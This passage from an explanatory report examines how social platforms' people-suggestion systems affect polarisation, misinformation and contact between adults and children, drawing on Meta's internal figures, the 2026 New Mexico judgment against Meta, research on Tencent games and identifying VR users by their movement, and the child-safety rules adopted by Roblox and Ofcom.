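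Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions. This may be because people who left the algorithmic feed still saw posts from accounts they had started following there. But only 24% of participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves, so they may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. For instance, they may have been less used to the algorithm's posts and so more easily influenced by them.

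Researchers working with Meta tested the effect of like-minded posts more directly during the 2020 US election. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, showed participants about a third less content from like-minded friends, pages and groups. Participants' views did not become measurably less extreme, and they felt no less hostile to the other party. Another experiment in the same project replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, which also had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

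Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the chronological feeds may have had no effect because people kept following the same accounts. That explanation works less well for the experiment on like-minded sources, because Facebook showed participants a third less from like-minded friends and pages they had already chosen. If those posts were keeping their opinions extreme, the reduction should have had some effect, unless opinions take much longer than an election campaign to change. The reduction may also have been too small, since participants still saw many posts from people who agreed with them.

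*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports a similar result for videos, based on experiments on YouTube. The main limitation is that the experiments tested only short-term exposure. Someone who joined Facebook in 2008 may have received friend suggestions for 18 years, and no experiment has lasted nearly as long. Averages can also hide large effects on a few people, such as those who joined extremist groups that Facebook suggested.

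The content of posts may affect polarisation more than whether the reader agrees with the people who wrote them. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers moved posts up or down X's feed if they expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. This influenced users' affective polarisation. A user could follow a politically balanced set of accounts and still become more hostile if the accounts on both sides mostly insulted each other.

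Researchers know more about what recommendation systems show people than about how this affects their opinions. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of 60 studies, found that the evidence on exposure was the most extensive and direct, while the results on polarisation were less consistent across platforms and methods. The claim that narrow exposure makes people more extreme therefore has the weakest support of the three. None of the studies described here tested the effect of people suggestions on opinions in a comparable field experiment.

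### Mixing two kinds of similarity

In April 2026, Dantas Franco and colleagues proposed a remedy that combines similarity of opinion with mutual friends. The chance that the platform suggests user j to user i is:

P = ρ × H + (1 − ρ) × S

S is the chance that a candidate is suggested under the rule based on mutual friends. H is the chance under a similar rule that favours people whose opinions are close to the user's. The exponent β sets how strongly H favours them. With β at 4, a candidate whose opinion is half as far from the user's is about 16 times as likely to be suggested. The combined chance is a weighted average of the two, with weight ρ on H and 1 − ρ on S. If a candidate has a 10% chance under H and a 2% chance under S, a ρ of 0.65 gives a combined chance of 7.2%.

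Either rule divided the simulated network if it was strong enough. When opinions counted for more, users split into two separate groups of roughly equal size. When mutual friends counted for more, there was usually one large, tightly connected group and many small ones that disagreed with it. Opinions then varied less, largely because most users were on the same side.

Dantas Franco and colleagues therefore also measured radicalisation, the average distance of opinions from neutral. If half the users are at 9 and half at −9, the spread and the radicalisation are both 9. If everyone is at 9, the spread is zero but the radicalisation is still 9. If half are at 2 and half at −2, people disagree without being extreme, and both measures are 2.

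The simulation came closest to this last result when the rule for opinions was strong, mutual friends had a weak influence (η below 0.4) and ρ was between 0.5 and 0.75. Even when η is 0.4, someone with four mutual friends is only about 1.7 times as likely to be suggested as someone with one. With these settings, the network had two groups with different views, but enough links between them to keep opinions from becoming as extreme as they otherwise would. When ρ was above 0.75, the groups drew apart and radicalisation rose again.

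Mutual friends divided the network in Santos and colleagues' model, but here they help to hold it together because matching people by opinion divides it more. If a platform already favours people with similar opinions, sharing a friend may be the only reason it ever suggests someone with opposing views. Adding a rule that matches people by opinion could make a network more divided if the platform currently gives opinions little weight.

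The proposal is still far from something a platform could adopt. Most of the simulations appear to have used only 100 users, although the supplement by Dantas Franco and colleagues reports a similar pattern with 300. The supplement also shows that the benefit is limited, since when β was 4 and ρ was above 0.65, radicalisation was lowest with a negative η, which means favouring people with fewer mutual friends. Every simulated user accepted every suggestion, whereas real users may ignore people they disagree with. A platform would also have to estimate the political opinions of all its users, including those who have never posted about politics.

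Santos and colleagues' results suggest a simpler change, which is to rely less on mutual friends. In a summary for the University of Amsterdam, they wrote that small changes to suggestions could significantly affect polarisation. The platform wouldn't need to know anyone's opinions. But users would probably accept fewer suggestions, and many would be shown fewer of the old friends and colleagues they hoped to find.

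### When diversity brings in misinformation

More varied suggestions can also introduce users to unreliable accounts. Tommasel and Menczer studied this using data on COVID-19 misinformation. According to Duskin and colleagues' summary of the study, friend suggestion methods that prioritised diverse connections suggested more accounts that spread misinformation, especially when those accounts were already well connected.

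This seems to conflict with the Twitter audit, where the Republican-side accounts with the least partisan networks also had the least misleading content available. The difference may lie in where a user starts. Suppose 2% of all accounts spread misinformation. Suggestions drawn from the whole network could lead a user who follows none of these accounts to follow some, but would lower the share for a user who starts with 10%. Duskin and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since suggestions made a large difference to accounts that began with a Republican, where misleading posts were more common, and very little to those that began with a Democrat.

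A rule that rewards difference would give an unreliable account a better chance of being suggested simply because nobody in the user's circle follows it. A platform that wants more varied suggestions therefore needs to judge reliability separately. It could exclude accounts that repeatedly spread false claims from its suggestions, then choose a varied list from the rest. This filter would make mistakes, and if it excluded more accounts from one party than from the other, that party's supporters would probably call it censorship.

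## Suggestions that connect adults with children

Platforms infer what a user wants largely from the accounts he already follows. If a man follows several 13-year-old gymnasts, the platform will probably suggest more girls of that age. He may be a coach, an uncle of one of the girls or a man with a sexual interest in children. The model only predicts whether he will follow the next girl, and he may well do so in all three cases, so it doesn't need to represent his motive.

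Suggestions can also expose many children to the same man. Instagram treats a user's existing followers as strong candidates to suggest to that user, so a man who follows hundreds of children is a strong candidate for each of them. Facebook gives higher acceptance scores to people who accept many requests. Other things being equal, a child who accepts every request, and is therefore easier to reach, will rank above a more careful child.

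Once one child accepts the man's request, the platform can suggest him to her friends too, through the same feedback loop that made the astronomer more visible on Twitter.

### What Meta's own figures showed

In June 2019, Meta's executives received an internal report on inappropriate interactions with children on Instagram. The report called accounts that the company had identified as predatory towards children "groomers", and found that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to these accounts were teenagers. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which decided the state's case against Meta, quotes this result.

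Unlike the 64% figure for extremist groups, this percentage can be compared with a baseline. The US Federal Trade Commission presented the 2019 report in its antitrust case against Meta. Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025) reports that minors made up 27% of the follow recommendations shown to groomers and 7% of those shown to all adults. The small difference between the 27% and the court's figure may come from counting recommendations instead of people, or minors instead of teenagers.

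Minors were thus almost four times as common among the suggestions to groomers. One would expect this from a system that learns from behaviour, since Meta had labelled these accounts for how they behaved towards children. Internal tests from the same month support this explanation more directly. They showed that users who followed minors' accounts would receive suggestions for similar accounts and see photos of teenagers in Explore, Instagram's page of recommended posts.

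The 7% also matters, because there are far more ordinary adults than groomers. Another internal estimate from 2019 was that 3.5 million profiles were conducting inappropriate interactions with children through Instagram's messages, according to *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by school districts suing Meta and other platforms in federal court. Instagram then had about a billion users, so this was roughly one profile for every 300 users.

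If one adult in 300 were a groomer and everyone received 100 suggestions, the groomer would see 27 minors, while the 300 adults together would see about 2,100. Only about 1.3% of the suggestions of minors would go to the groomer. Most of the others would be harmless, since 18-year-olds have friends who are 17 and aunts follow their nieces. But Meta's label covered only the groomers it had identified, and Instagram was also suggesting minors to groomers it had not identified.

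Bloomberg Law also reports that, over three months in 2019, Instagram recommended 2 million minors' accounts to groomers. The school districts' brief gives nearly the same number for three months in 2023, but that date is probably a mistake. According to the brief, 22% of those recommendations led to a follow request. Even if Instagram recommended each child only once, that would be about 440,000 requests. The brief doesn't say how many the children accepted.

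The best-known figure for Facebook is weaker evidence. In an internal chat in October 2020, an employee wrote that People You May Know "was responsible for 80% of violating adult/minor connections". The judgment doesn't explain how the figure was calculated or which connections counted as violating. It also gives no figure for harmless connections between adults and minors, so we can't tell whether People You May Know accounted for a larger share of dangerous connections than of harmless ones. If the 80% figure is accurate, suggestions still had a part in most of the dangerous connections Meta knew about, although some of those adults would have found the children in other ways.

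Fortune (2024) reported that internal Meta messages and presentations from 2020 and 2021, unredacted in the New Mexico case, showed that the company knew about the risk in People You May Know.

### The New Mexico judgment

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. In March 2026 a jury found that the company had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in total. After a second trial without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta's platforms had contributed to a public nuisance. He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm, including $420 million for treatment. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) gives the combined total as $942 million.

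Neither sum measures the harm done by people suggestions. The jury was asked how many young people had used the platforms without being properly informed of the risks, and the fund deals mainly with mental health. An expert witness estimated that 70,784 children in New Mexico experienced sexual abuse involving technology in 2023, but that figure isn't limited to Meta's platforms or to contacts that began with a suggestion.

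The judge found that, for grooming, sextortion (threatening to publish someone's intimate images) and similar crimes, recommended connections between adults and adolescents created the most significant harm. He also found that Meta's systems recommend vulnerable children to sexual predators, and predators to children, when they predict that this will lead to engagement. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, had testified that "the product is very good at connecting people with interests", including men whose interest is little girls.

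The judge rejected Meta's defence under Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, because the state's claim concerned the platforms' design. He then imposed duties on Meta for five years. The company may not recommend the account of anyone under 18 to an adult who isn't already connected to it. Adults can still search for a child by name or username, so that relatives and family friends can find one another, but they can't message the child unless the two are connected.

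The order contains no matching ban on suggesting adults to teenagers. It also doesn't require Meta to change its models. The state had asked for changes to the algorithms, but the judge considered its requests vague and likely to conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. Meta could therefore still predict that a man will follow a 13-year-old, as long as it removes her from his suggestions before he sees them.

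WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, is exempt from the order. The judge found that it doesn't recommend people or content and hadn't contributed to the nuisance. He decided that the privacy benefits of its end-to-end encryption, which prevents even Meta from reading messages, outweighed some risk to adolescents. A psychiatrist had testified that social media, including WhatsApp, lets predators target children from many places. Her evidence is compatible with the exemption, because an adult can contact a child on WhatsApp even if WhatsApp didn't introduce them. But an adult who meets a child through a suggestion on Instagram can still continue the conversation on WhatsApp.

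Meta said it would appeal. If it appeals and posts a bond, the five-year period is paused until the appeal ends. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, reported that the company had no deadline for introducing the changes, which apply only to children in New Mexico. It is unclear whether any of the changes are in force as of December 2026.

### Meta's defence

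Meta has said publicly that it works hard to protect people and has been open about how difficult it is to find and remove "bad actors". It said this after both the jury's verdict (TheWrap, *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*) and the August ruling (Fortune, 2026). In the antitrust case, it called the government's evidence out of context and years old. Guy Rosen, its chief information security officer, testified that the whole industry has the same difficulties.

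Meta also says it began work in 2018 to restrict recommendations for potentially suspicious adults. In 2021 it introduced technology to identify adults who had, for example, been blocked by a teenager. The company says it doesn't suggest teenagers to these adults or these adults to teenagers.

The judge's findings are better evidence of how Instagram and Facebook worked in 2020 than of how they work now. He used the present tense to describe what Meta's systems do, but the documents he quoted on this point are from 2019 and 2020, before Meta introduced that technology. He also acknowledged that the company had made significant improvements during the lawsuit.

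The school districts allege that the problem continued. Their brief says a 2022 internal audit found that Instagram had recommended 1.4 million potential offenders to teenagers in a single day. It also quotes a document that they say shows People You May Know was still suggesting minors to "potentially suspicious adults", and those adults to minors, at the end of 2023. If both claims are right, the 2021 technology failed to prevent many of these suggestions.

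But the brief doesn't explain how strong the evidence had to be before Meta counted someone as a potential offender. A loose definition would include many innocent people. The plaintiffs' lawyers also chose which passages to quote. According to a news report carried by ArcaMax, the court had sealed most of the records, so the reporters could not check them.

### Evidence from outside Meta

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal, working with researchers at Stanford University and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reported that Instagram's recommendations helped people who traded in sexual material involving children find each other. When test accounts viewed a single account in this network, Instagram began to suggest others in it. The Stanford researchers identified 405 accounts that advertised such material and were apparently run by children themselves. Meta set up an internal task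 force in response.

Unlike Carol, the fictional conservative to whom Facebook suggested QAnon, these test accounts had already visited part of the network. So the tests show that Instagram made it easier for someone who had found one seller to find more, but not that it led people to that first seller.

The *MDL 3047 School District and Local Government Entities First Amended Master Complaint*, filed in the same federal litigation, alleges that Quick Add, Snapchat's feature for suggesting people, also endangers children. A representative of New Mexico testified in the Meta case that Snapchat is the main platform criminals use for sextortion. The criminals could have met their victims on another app and moved to Snapchat to exchange pictures, so this testimony doesn't show that Quick Add introduced them.

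### Private accounts and how well they work

Making teenagers' accounts private by default can protect them, because strangers then can't see their posts without permission. The school districts' brief gives an account of why Meta took years to do this. It says that Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended the change in 2020. The growth team opposed it, predicting that after five years 2.2% fewer teenagers would be using Instagram each day, and Meta did not make the change then.

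The brief also cites an internal estimate that private accounts would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's messages. It multiplies this by 365 and describes the result, about 1.9 billion, as unwanted interactions between adults and minors. But the estimate, as the brief first presents it, isn't limited to messages from adults, so some of the interactions may have been spam or insults from classmates.

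In March 2021 Meta began offering new users under 16 a choice between a private and a public account, with private selected by default. Instagram went further on 17 September 2024, when it introduced Teen Accounts. According to *Scary Feeds*, Accountable Tech's critical report on the feature, these accounts combine private profiles with limits on messages from adults and on some kinds of content. Teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to relax the settings.

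The 5Rights Foundation (2025), which campaigns for children's rights online, tested Instagram's Teen Accounts in April 2025 by creating accounts for fictional teenagers. Instagram suggested adults' accounts to them as soon as they signed up, and it regularly encouraged them to add strangers. The fictional teenagers could send message requests to adults, but adults could message them only if each followed the other. Many adult-owned accounts are harmless, and some of those suggested may have belonged to singers or athletes. Still, the New Mexico order doesn't prohibit suggesting adults' accounts to teenagers, and these suggestions can lead to the mutual follows that allow adults to message them.

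A survey of 13- to 15-year-olds later that year suggested that unwanted contact was still common. TIME (2025) reported that nearly 60% had encountered unsafe content and unwanted messages on Instagram in the previous six months. Of those who had received unwanted messages, nearly 60% believed that some came from adults, and nearly 40% said that a sender wanted a sexual or romantic relationship. Three child advocacy groups produced the survey, and Meta disputed it as biased. The reported results don't include how the senders found the teenagers, so we can't determine from them whether suggestions were to blame.

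### Keeping children out of suggestions

A great advantage of the New Mexico rule is that Meta doesn't have to know who is dangerous. In the example of 300 adults, it would remove all 2,100 suggestions of minors, including the 27 shown to the groomer. Ofcom, the British regulator, has also adopted rules on suggesting children's accounts.

The rule can't stop adults from finding children by other means. In a 2018 email quoted in the school districts' brief, Rosen described someone looking up a girl on Instagram or Facebook and then messaging her, with no suggestion involved. The brief also alleges that Instagram showed teenagers' Reels, which are short videos, to large numbers of adult strangers.

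The order also blocks some suggestions that teenagers would want. When a pupil turns 18 in the last year of school, Meta has to stop suggesting her younger classmates to her. That seems a small loss, since she can still search for them by name. Another clause could block far more suggestions, because it requires that private accounts belonging to people under 18 "shall not be recommended", without specifying to whom. Taken literally, this would prevent Instagram from suggesting most teenagers even to other teenagers, since their accounts are private by default.

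Teenagers already have trouble finding each other on Instagram. YPulse's *Internal documents reveal Instagram is struggling to win back teens* (2025) summarises documents obtained by the Washington Post, according to which 60% of young users added nobody on their first day. Instagram was suggesting accounts to them at the time, so its suggestions can't have been meeting the need very well. But a complete ban on these suggestions would leave a teenager at a new school to search for classmates whose full names she may not know.

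### Requiring mutual friends

A less drastic rule is to suggest a teenager only to people who share some friends with her. Snap announced in January 2022 that Snapchat's Quick Add would no longer suggest users under 18 to anyone who didn't have a certain number of friends in common with them. The rule has become more important as Snapchat has come to rely on embeddings, which can match two people who have no mutual friends.

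Requiring mutual friends before suggesting an adult and a child to each other works well against an adult who has no link to the child's school or town. It works less well with each of the child's friends who accepts him. A mutual friend may also make him seem safer, because the child will assume that her friends know him. The rule does nothing about adults who already belong to a child's circle, such as a coach or a neighbour.

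Requiring a minimum number of mutual friends for a suggestion mostly disadvantages teenagers with few friends on the platform. A popular 15-year-old shares friends with nearly everyone in her year and would hardly notice the rule. A boy who has just moved to town would get almost no suggestions, and neither would a gay teenager hoping to meet others outside a small community. Raising the minimum makes the rule safer but shuts out more of these teenagers.

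### Detecting suspicious adults

Meta's 2021 technology restricts only the adults who seem dangerous, so Meta can still suggest other people to teenagers. But the evidence often comes from children, who may block an adult only after he has approached them, or not at all if they trust him. An adult may also get a clean record by opening a new account.

Even a good detector will make many mistakes, because so few adults are groomers. The table applies two hypothetical detectors to a million adults, of whom 3,500 are groomers, close to the proportion in Meta's 2019 estimate. The strict detector, which flags an adult only on strong evidence, catches 60% of groomers and wrongly flags 0.5% of other adults. The loose one catches 90% and wrongly flags 10%.

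| Who is restricted | Groomers caught | Groomers missed | Other adults restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults flagged by the strict detector | 2,100 | 1,400 | about 5,000 |
| Adults flagged by the loose detector | 3,150 | 350 | about 100,000 |
| All adults | 3,500 | 0 | 996,500 |

About 70% of the people flagged by the strict detector are innocent, so Meta couldn't fairly delete their accounts on that evidence alone. But if Meta only stops suggesting teenagers to the people it flags, most will never notice, and the loose detector becomes a reasonable choice. A platform should therefore require much less evidence to remove children from someone's suggestions than to ban that person. New Mexico's order treats every adult as a possible danger when Meta makes suggestions, as in the last row, but Meta must disable an adult's accounts only if there is evidence of child sexual exploitation.

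### Estimating age

All these rules depend on knowing which users are children. Even detecting suspicious behaviour requires knowing whether the people someone approaches are children. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court called age verification "the key to making Meta's platforms safe for adolescents". Without it, adults can pass as teenagers and young children can pass as adults. The fictional teenagers in the 5Rights test had signed up with only a date of birth.

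Platforms can estimate age from what people post and do online, and can ask for proof. The judge thought this would be fairly easy around 18, when many people have a driving licence or a history of purchases. It is much harder around 13, because children of that age rarely have identification and the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act restricts collecting data from those under 13 that could be used to train a better model.

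New Mexico wanted stricter checks, and Meta warned that it would have to withdraw its services from the state if the court ordered age verification, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). The judge mostly adopted Meta's proposals, which he called "far from ideal or sufficient". Meta must keep improving its age estimates and try to develop a model for recognising children under 13 within two years. If Meta predicts that a user is under 13, it must ask for proof of age and mark the account for deletion if the user provides none within 30 days. Peter Ormerod, a law professor quoted by Huamani and Schuettler, said that age verification can protect privacy but "is not easy".

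Missing ages have weakened Meta's protections before. The school districts allege that in February 2022, almost a year after Meta promised to stop adults from messaging teenagers who didn't follow them, half of message requests to teenagers still came from adults. According to their brief, one cause was that the block didn't apply to people whose age Meta couldn't predict. An employee complained that the company's age models were "totally blind" to groomers who claimed to be minors.

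The New Mexico order requires Meta to treat a user as under 18 if it believes he is but can't estimate his exact age. This is sensible for limits on notifications or screen time, where a mistake at worst annoys an adult. For suggestions it can be dangerous, because an adult whom Meta mistakes for a teenager will escape the rules that separate adults from children. A safer policy would treat a user whose age is in doubt as a child when deciding whether to suggest him to adults, and as an adult when deciding whether to suggest children to him.

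Under that policy, a 14-year-old whose age Meta couldn't confirm would disappear from adults' suggestions, but she would also receive no suggestions of other teenagers. To get those suggestions back, she would have to prove her age, and at 14 she may have no document that does so.

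## Suggestions in games and virtual reality

On a social network, a stranger usually has to send a request or message and wait for an answer. In an online game or virtual reality (VR) world, people meet as avatars, the figures that represent them, and may be able to talk as soon as they enter the same room. Even if the platform suggests only the room and not the people in it, two players can spend an hour together there before either thinks of adding the other as a friend.

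A room suggestion can introduce a user to many people at once. A girl who joins a room with 29 other players may meet all of them, although the platform has predicted only that each of them would like the game.

Roblox, where people play games that other users have built, recommends games to each player on its home page. Roblox (2026) announced in June that it would judge these games by how well they keep players over 28 days instead of seven, and would give game creators the full list of signals and their relative importance. Roblox's *Inside the Tech* describes training models on the sequence of games a person has played, to learn which parts of it predict what they will want next. A game can keep its players because it is fun or because they have made friends there, but an adult who returns every day because children play there also improves its retention.

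### Finding teammates in Tencent's games

Tencent has published several accounts of how it suggests friends to players. *Large-Scale Network Embedding in Apache Spark* (Lin, 2021) describes one system, which drew candidates from the 50 non-friends whose embeddings were closest to the player's. Tencent also suggests game communities to keep players, according to *LPS-GNN*.

Wang and colleagues' model, FROG, uses players' skill, profile pictures and nicknames, as well as the number of times two people have already played together. The researchers reasoned, for example, that someone with a cartoon profile picture is more likely to be interested in others who have one.

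The training data covered seven days of suggestions and counted a suggestion as a success if the player sent a request. FROG therefore learned whom players approach, whether or not the other person welcomed the request. On past data, its hit rate for the first five suggestions was 7% higher than logistic regression's in one game and 32% higher in another. Both models had the same information, so the difference came from how they combined it.

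Tencent then tested FROG for 15 days in a first-person shooter, with nearly 29 million users randomly assigned to FROG or to the strongest competing model. Each list contained ten suggestions. Wang and colleagues report acceptance rates of 57.14% for FROG and 42.86% for its competitor. These are very unlikely to be the actual shares of suggestions that players accepted, because they add up to exactly 100% and the researchers had described successful examples as sparse in their training data. The two figures may have been scaled, in which case their ratio is more informative, and by that measure FROG's acceptance rate was a third higher than its competitor's.

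With FROG, 62.5% of new friendships led to further interaction in the game, compared with 50.0% with the other model. If both ratios are right, FROG produced about 1.67 times (1.33 × 1.25) as many friendships with later interaction per suggestion shown. This is a large gain, but the test did not measure how often players blocked or reported their new friends.

*A Large-scale Friend Suggestion Architecture* points out that players may avoid friends and other people they know, which makes the friendship network useless for predicting whom they would like to play with. Its model relies on sequences of game behaviour instead. This could also protect privacy, since a teacher who plays under a nickname may not want the game to suggest her pupils. But a model that learns from playing habits can still suggest them to her if they play the same games at the same hours as she does.

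A good teammate may also be someone with different skills. *Prefer2SD* (2025) describes a method in which a person helps balance similarity and diversity among in-game suggestions.

### What a shared room records

A VR headset and its two hand controllers track the position and angle of the user's head and hands, usually 60 to 144 times a second. In a multiplayer world, the user's device sends this information to a server, which passes it to other people's devices so they can draw the user's avatar. The server's operator could therefore record who stood near whom, for how long and whether they faced each other.

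Such a record would be good evidence of friendship, but it could also expose people. Suppose eight people attend a weekly VR meeting about gambling problems, all under nicknames. A platform that ranked candidates by time spent together would put the other seven near the top of each person's list. If one of them also used the account with his family, the others might learn who he was. This risk is an inference from the data that VR produces and from what happened to the psychiatrist's patients on Facebook. Wang and colleagues list games played together among FROG's inputs, but not the distance between avatars.

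In a crowded virtual room, the software may also have to choose which people to bring to a user's attention. *VRBubble* (2022) addressed a version of this problem for people with visual impairments who can't see which avatars are nearby. It used the anthropologist Edward Hall's theory that people keep different distances for different relationships. For each social distance, users could choose to follow avatars through short tones, spoken notifications or realistic sound effects.

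Twelve people with visual impairments compared VRBubble with a standard audio beacon. The researchers examined how well participants identified avatars and how much the sounds distracted them from other social tasks. Participants found that VRBubble gave them information about avatars that they couldn't get before, and they wanted to adjust the sounds for different situations.

VRBubble selects people by distance and doesn't predict whom the user will like. A platform could add such a prediction and make some avatars larger, louder or easier to notice. This would in effect suggest people without showing a list, and anyone the software kept in the background would have no way to tell.

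### Identifying people by how they move

Movement can also reveal who is behind an avatar. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied 55,541 players of Beat Saber, a VR game in which people slice approaching blocks in time to music. The players had installed an extension that uploads a recording of each performance to a public leaderboard. The researchers trained a model on five minutes of movement from each player, then tested whether it could recognise the same people in other sessions, almost always on different days.

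| Movement used to identify a player | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 48.45% |
| 10 seconds | 73.20% |
| 1 minute | 92.78% |
| 100 seconds | 94.33% |

A random guess would be right once in 55,541 attempts. The model recognised players from their movement in the second before and the second after each cut. For the head and each hand, Nair and colleagues took three measures of position and four of orientation, and calculated the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of each. That gives 3 × 7 × 5, or 105, numbers for each second. Another 22 described the block and the cut, so that the model could compare people who were doing the same thing.

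The most useful measurements reflected height and arm length. The top eight provided about 12 bits of information, enough to tell apart roughly 4,000 people (2¹² is 4,096). Distinguishing 55,541 people takes nearly 16 bits, and the remaining bits had to come largely from how people moved. Movement accounted for 73.9% of the model's information gain, compared with 22.9% for fixed physical measurements.

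This weakens the protection that people get from keeping separate accounts. The sex worker whom Facebook suggested to her clients had kept her work contact details separate. In VR, she would bring the same body and habits of movement to both accounts. Anyone who recorded five minutes of her movements under one account could train a model and use it to look for her under the other. Other players could do this as well as the platform, because their devices also receive her movements.

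Nair and colleagues did not test this directly. They treated every account as a different person, although some players probably had two, so correctly matching such a player to their other account would have counted as an error. The right answer was also always among the model's choices. Someone searching for a person who might not be in the data would have to decide when a match was too weak to trust, and would sometimes mistake a stranger for that person.

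The result may not carry over fully to a VR meeting or party, where people don't repeat the same precise actions. Practice made Beat Saber players easier to recognise, with more than 99.5% accuracy for those who had uploaded at least 100 recordings, so casual users may be harder to identify. But in an earlier laboratory study, Miller and colleagues identified 511 people with 95% accuracy from five minutes of their movement as they watched 360-degree videos, which involves little activity. In a small community, height and posture may be enough to identify someone.

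Nair and colleagues left defences to later work, but their results suggest what a defence would need to hide. A headset could disguise its user's height and arm length before sending anything to the server. This would remove the most useful measurements but leave the patterns of movement, which carried most of the information. Blurring the movements as well should protect users better, but it would make the experience somewhat worse. A Beat Saber player would notice a small error in her hand's position, though someone chatting in a virtual café might not. The headset would have to make these changes itself, because the company that runs the server would still see the original data if they were made there.

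The study measured how well people can be recognised, not harm. It contains no evidence that a platform has used movement to link accounts or suggest friends.

### Friend suggestions on Roblox

In December 2022, Roblox added friend suggestions and a tool for finding people through phone contacts. Roblox (2023) described both in its annual review and said that Friend Recommendations were for people aged 13 and over. TechCrunch's *Roblox will let 13+ users import contacts and add recommended friends* reported that the company would suggest only people who were highly likely to know each other, such as those who shared several friends or had recently interacted in a game. Users eligible for the contact tool could stop others from finding them by phone number.

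Roblox had the same commercial reason for these features as other platforms. Its advertisement for an engineer to work on People You May Know and a "Friendship Score" listed the goals as "friending growth and user retention". Roblox has named some of the signals behind its friend suggestions, but not their weights or how the model combines them. Outsiders therefore know much less about these suggestions than game creators now know about Roblox's game recommendations.

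The signals are also weaker evidence of acquaintance than on Facebook. Roblox renamed friends "Connections" in July 2025, explaining that users often add others for a shared goal in a game, so their lists can include people they rarely interact with (Roblox, 2025). Two players with five mutual friends may therefore be strangers. An adult can also create a recent interaction by entering a game that children play and talking to them. If Roblox treated that interaction as a sign that they knew each other, it could suggest a 13-year-old to the adult.

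There is no direct evidence of how often this happens. Meta's figures on Instagram's suggestions to groomers can't be applied to Roblox, because Roblox uses different signals and has many more young users.

### Who can contact a child on Roblox

Roblox has recently focused mostly on limiting who can talk to whom. Users must now pass an age check to chat, usually by letting the company estimate their age from images of their face. Roblox's *Friends are Back* (2026) set out the rules in April and also restored the word "friends". Some of the rules were due to take effect in the following weeks.

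| Age | Chat | Adding a Trusted Friend |
|---|---|---|
| Under 9 | Off unless a parent allows it | Needs a parent's consent |
| 9 to 12 | On by default, with a similar age group and Trusted Friends | Needs a parent's consent |
| 13 and over | Available after an age check | By scanning a QR code in person or importing phone contacts; more ways planned |

Trusted Friends can chat even if they belong to different age groups, so a student away at university can, for example, talk to a younger brother. Roblox filters and monitors their conversations and doesn't allow photos or videos in chat. In June 2026, Roblox also launched two kinds of account for under-16s worldwide, which match chat, games and parental controls to the user's age, as Telecompaper's *Roblox rolls out new accounts for under 16s worldwide* reported.

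Under the Trusted Friends rules, a QR scan or a saved phone number counts as a sign that two people already know each other. The phone number is the weaker sign, since an adult may have persuaded a teenager to share it on another app. The April rules also don't cover who may appear in Friend Recommendations. A ban on chat between strangers makes a bad suggestion less dangerous, but an adult who is shown a child's account still learns the username and can look for the child elsewhere.

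Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has tested some of these protections. Clayton Utz's *Social media minimum age restrictions* summarises nine commitments that Roblox made to the regulator in September 2025, including private accounts for under-16s and limits on unsolicited contact from adults. According to PC Gamer, Roblox also agreed to ban voice chat for 13- to 15-year-olds; younger children were already barred from it. Roblox told eSafety at the end of 2025 that it had delivered on its commitments. eSafety replied in February 2026, in *Roblox on notice over ongoing concerns about online child grooming*, that it would check for itself.

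eSafety's testers found that adults could still send connection requests to young Australian children without a parent's consent. Adults and children could also answer each other's posts on forums outside the games. Anyone on Roblox could see a child's profile and the names of the child's connections, so an adult who had found one child could find her friends without the platform suggesting them. eSafety published these findings in August 2026, when Roblox agreed to court-enforceable changes while maintaining that it already met its obligations. The tests took place earlier that year, so some may predate the April rules or the new accounts.

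The findings are stronger evidence than a comparison with Instagram, because the testers used Roblox itself. But the testers measured which contacts were possible, not how many adults made them or how many children were harmed. eSafety (2026) also warns that offenders can first meet children in games with open, shared worlds before moving to encrypted messages or other services. Harm that begins in a Roblox game may therefore appear in another company's records.

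Roblox had three months to prevent unknown adults from contacting children without parental consent and to make children's accounts private by default. It also agreed to let an independent auditor assess its protections, including its age estimates. The auditor could help settle how much suggestions matter by counting how many of the requests adults sent to children followed a friend recommendation and how many followed a game the two had played together.

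## Legal duties and liability for suggestions

Roblox's agreement with eSafety binds only Roblox, but in the United Kingdom the regulator Ofcom has adopted a measure on friend suggestions that covers many services. The measure is part of a code of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023.

### Britain's rule on children's networks

Under Ofcom's code on illegal content, a platform should not suggest connections to children or suggest children as connections to anyone else. Ofcom calls these suggestions "network expansion prompts". The platform should also hide children's connection lists, leave children out of the connection lists that others can see, and stop people from sending direct messages to children they aren't connected to.

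The measure applies to services of any size where the risk of grooming is high, and to services with more than 7 million monthly British users where the risk is medium. 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed* criticised Ofcom for linking these defaults to the risk of grooming, because under Britain's separate code on age-appropriate design, every service that children are likely to use should have them. The measure took effect on 17 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Defaults protections for minors in Ofcom Codes of Practice*.

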